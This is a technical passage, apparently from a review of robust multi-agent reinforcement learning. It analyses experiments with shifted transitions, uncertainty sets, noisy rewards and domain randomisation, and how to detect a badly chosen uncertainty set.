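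Tuning on perturbed simulators gives a radius that works for the perturbations the designer thought to include. This radius need not equal the distance between the original simulator and any perturbed version, because a range of radii may lead to the same policy.

### A test with shifted transitions

Ghosh and colleagues test this kind of training in a small synthetic game with four agents and two stages. Each agent first chooses a safe or a risky action. If a fraction $\rho$ of the agents chooses the risky action, the group falls into a trap with probability $(0.6+\sigma)\rho$, where $\sigma$ measures the shift at deployment and is zero in training. If the group avoids the trap, its reward level tends to be higher when more agents have chosen the risky action.

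One test compares agents trained with a total variation radius of 0.3 with agents trained by the same method with a radius of zero. After training, the policies are frozen and the shift $\sigma$ is raised in steps from 0 to 0.5, with three random seeds and 200 evaluation episodes per seed. Without a shift, the non-robust agents earn 0.392 on average and the robust ones 0.338. The two groups earn the same at a shift of about 0.1. At 0.4, the non-robust agents earn 0.063 and the robust ones 0.277.

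The size of the fall is plausible, because at a shift of 0.4 the group is certain to be trapped if all four agents take the risk. The test also suits the robust method well, because the shift only moves probability towards the trap, as a total variation adversary would choose to do.

A second experiment varies the training radius:

| Training radius | Return without a shift | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
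|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 0.1 of radius, and returns hardly change above 0.2. A likely reason is that the agents have already switched to safer actions by that point.

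The table does not specify whether the ± values measure variation over episodes or over seeds. If they are standard deviations over the 150 episodes behind each entry, the gain under the shift is clear, but the loss in performance from robustness without a shift could be due to chance. If they are standard deviations over the three seeds, even the gain from a radius of 0.3 is only about twice its standard error.

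The size of the shift that a radius of 0.3 covers depends on the joint action. When the shift is $\sigma$, the real row lies $\sigma\rho$ from the simulator's in total variation. At a shift of 0.4, the real row is outside the set if all four agents take the risk, but well inside it if only two do. If only one does, the shift raises the probability of the trap by 0.1, while the adversary may raise it by 0.3. A joint-action set represents this kind of shared-parameter error poorly.

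Ghosh and colleagues also train MORNAVI, Farhat and colleagues' algorithm, with a radius of 0.3. Its return falls from about 0.367 to 0.156 as the shift rises from 0 to 0.5, much more steeply than the return of Ghosh and colleagues' own robust agents. The two methods aim at the same worst case, so the difference must come from how they learn. To keep the computation tractable, each agent in these experiments learns independently, without the equilibrium computation that the theory requires. The results therefore show that training with a worst-case target can help, but not that the agents reached a robust equilibrium.

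### A game where the set should make no difference

Zheng and Lin use another synthetic game, with two players, five states and three stages. In the starting state, each player chooses 0 or 1. Each choice of 1 shifts 0.2 of probability from a neutral state, split equally between two other states, one favoured by each player. At each stage, a player receives a reward of 1 in its own favoured state, 0 in the other player's and 0.45 in the neutral state. The fifth is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the players cannot leave.

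In the simulator, the process stays in a favoured state once it gets there. At deployment, it moves from that state to the fail state with probability $\rho$ at the next transition. Zheng and Lin report that, averaged over 100 seeds, their robust algorithm increasingly outperforms the non-robust NQOVI as $\rho$ grows. In versions of the game that are less sensitive to the shift, the robust algorithm does worse.

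An exact calculation shows how much is at stake, assuming that the starting state pays nothing. Choosing 1 changes a player's expected return by

$$0.1(2-\rho)-0.2\times0.9=0.02-0.1\rho,$$

whatever the other player does. In the simulator, both players therefore choose 1 and get 0.85 each. If they keep that policy at deployment, each gets $0.85-0.2\rho$, compared with 0.81 if both had chosen 0. Caution costs 0.04 when there is no shift and saves 0.16 when $\rho=1$.

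However, the uncertainty set that Zheng and Lin define should not make the players choose 0. It puts a ball around every factor, so the adversary can also send the process from the neutral state to the fail state. With radius $\sigma$, choosing 1 changes a player's robust value by

$$(1-\sigma)\big[0.1(2-\sigma)-0.2\times0.45(2-\sigma)\big]=0.01(1-\sigma)(2-\sigma),$$

which is positive at every radius below 1. The robust equilibrium is then the same as the simulator's. Changing the neutral reward doesn't help, because it moves the switching point for both kinds of player equally.

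If the printed description is complete, the reported difference must have another cause, such as incomplete learning or an implementation whose adversary does not perturb the neutral state. That would be a sensible choice, because the deployment shift affects only the favoured states. If the uncertainty set had balls around only the two factors that govern what happens after a favoured state, the players would switch to 0 at a radius of 0.2, the same value of $\rho$ at which choosing 0 becomes better.

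### Tests with noisy rewards

In the keep-away test of Zhang and colleagues, where the noise affects only the rewards, the robust agent's score without noise is lower by far more than the margin of error. Its advantage is clear at a noise level of 3, but at levels 1 and 2 it is slightly too small to distinguish from chance, judging by the 95 per cent confidence intervals. Those intervals may be too narrow, because the 25 comparisons behind each average reuse only five trained versions of each player.

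In physical deception, two agents try to occupy a target landmark while misleading an adversary about which landmark it is. These are the agents' success rates against an adversary trained with the non-robust method, MADDPG:

| Noise level | MADDPG agents | Robust agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

At a noise level of 2, the adversary also reaches the target more often against the robust agents, in 66 per cent of episodes compared with 54. The robust agents are better at occupying the target but no better at hiding it. When the rewards are noisy, it is hard to tell whether such differences come from the worst-case objective or from nature's network smoothing the noise, since the network's penalty also fits it to the observed rewards.

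### Averaging over simulators

Domain randomisation is a common alternative to worst-case training. The designer varies parameters such as friction, mass and delay, and trains the agents to maximise their average return over the resulting spread of simulators. Each simulator has one value of each parameter, so the errors remain consistent across rows. If all agents average over the same spread, a zero-sum game stays zero-sum, unlike a game in which each agent has its own adversary.

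Training on an average can miss a risk that a robust set would account for. Suppose the probability of a blockage when one vehicle goes alone is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.35. Only one transition matters at the junction, so training on this range is the same as training on its mean of 0.25, and the equilibria don't change. A robust vehicle that considers the same range, and assumes the simulator is correct when both wait, plans for the worst case of 0.35 and does not go.

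Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how much the designer cares about the worst conditions. Suppose nine junctions in ten have a blockage probability of 0.25 and the tenth, on a wet slope, has 0.65. The average is 0.29, so a vehicle trained on the spread can still go alone, for an average return of 1.01, but its return at the wet junction is only 0.65. A vehicle that plans for the worst junction waits. If the other vehicle waits too, the return is 1 at every junction, which is 0.01 lower on average but 0.35 higher at the wet junction.

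Robust training should therefore have to beat both domain randomisation and training on a single simulator. None of the three sets of experiments above includes agents trained on randomised transitions. In the trap game, averaging over shifts spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 would raise the trap probability in training from $0.6\rho$ to $0.8\rho$. This would also make the agents more cautious, so part of the reported advantage might not require training against a worst case. A fair comparison would use the same range of simulators for both methods and report the average and lowest returns.

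### Evidence for a multi-agent effect

Farhat and colleagues write that vulnerability to model mismatch is "magnified exponentially in the multi-agent context", but they do not measure this effect. When policies are frozen, the number of agents affects the earlier bound on the change in value only through the row error $\delta$. If the agents move independently and the simulator is equally wrong about each one, $\delta$ grows at most in proportion to the number of agents. Stronger amplification would require agents that keep adapting to one another or a simulator whose errors grow faster than the number of agents.

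An experiment could separate these effects by varying the number of agents while keeping the error in each agent's movement fixed. Researchers would first freeze the policies and measure the drop in return, then let the agents adapt and measure any further change. Ghosh and colleagues freeze the policies but always use four agents, so their results cannot show whether the drop grows with the number of agents.

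Evidence from physical systems is also weaker than the motivation for these games suggests. The racing reports that motivated Zhang and colleagues come from DeepRacer, but that platform's paper demonstrates a single-agent problem, in which one small car learns to drive from camera images. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments entirely in simulation and leave a test on multi-car racing to future work. Zheng and Lin, and Ghosh and colleagues, also worked only in simulation, using games built to contain a conflict between risk and safety. All these experiments test whether robust training can help against a known change, but not whether the changes resemble those that real teams of robots or vehicles encounter.

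### Recognising a badly chosen set

An overly large set may produce agents that refuse useful actions, such as two vehicles that both wait at every junction. Ordinary deployment will not reveal the mistake, because neither vehicle ever goes and nobody sees what would have happened. The designer has to test the avoided action in safe conditions and compare the results with the worst-case row that rules it out. If the vehicles wait because the set allows a blockage probability of 0.35, 150 trial crossings with a blockage rate of 0.25 would reject 0.35 at 95 per cent confidence. This takes far less data than estimating every row. If the trials reject the worst case, the designer can shrink the ball around that row without changing the rest of the set.

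Robust and non-robust agents may also perform equally well at deployment. If neither group does worse than in simulation, the shift was harmless and the test reveals little about the set. If both lose the same amount, the designer should compare the robust values of the two policies. If these are equal, the agents have no reason to change their behaviour under this set, as in Zheng and Lin's game as described. A larger radius may not help then, and the designer may need to change which rows the adversary can alter. If the robust policy has a clearly higher robust value but no advantage at deployment, the real shift probably differs from the ones that make the non-robust policy fail.

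Returns below the guaranteed minimum can reveal that a set misses the real error. The same check works for the probability of a single event. In the earlier crossing example, the simulator gives a collision probability of 0.02 when the robot crosses and its partner brakes early. With a radius of 0.1, the set allows at most 0.12. If 164 of 1,000 real crossings end in a collision, the lower confidence limit is 0.125, so the designer can conclude that the model does not cover the real behavior. The partner's recorded brake commands can then show whether it chose to brake late, in which case the designer needs a set that covers changes in its policy, or its brakes responded late, in which case the transition radius is too small.

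Returns above the minimum do not prove that the set contains the real environment, because an error outside the set may be harmless. Before deployment, the designer should therefore also test the agents on kinds of shift not used to choose the radius. In the trap game, one such test would let the trap catch the group even when every agent plays safe. The set that Ghosh and colleagues use excludes that possibility at every radius, and their reported tests do not include it.
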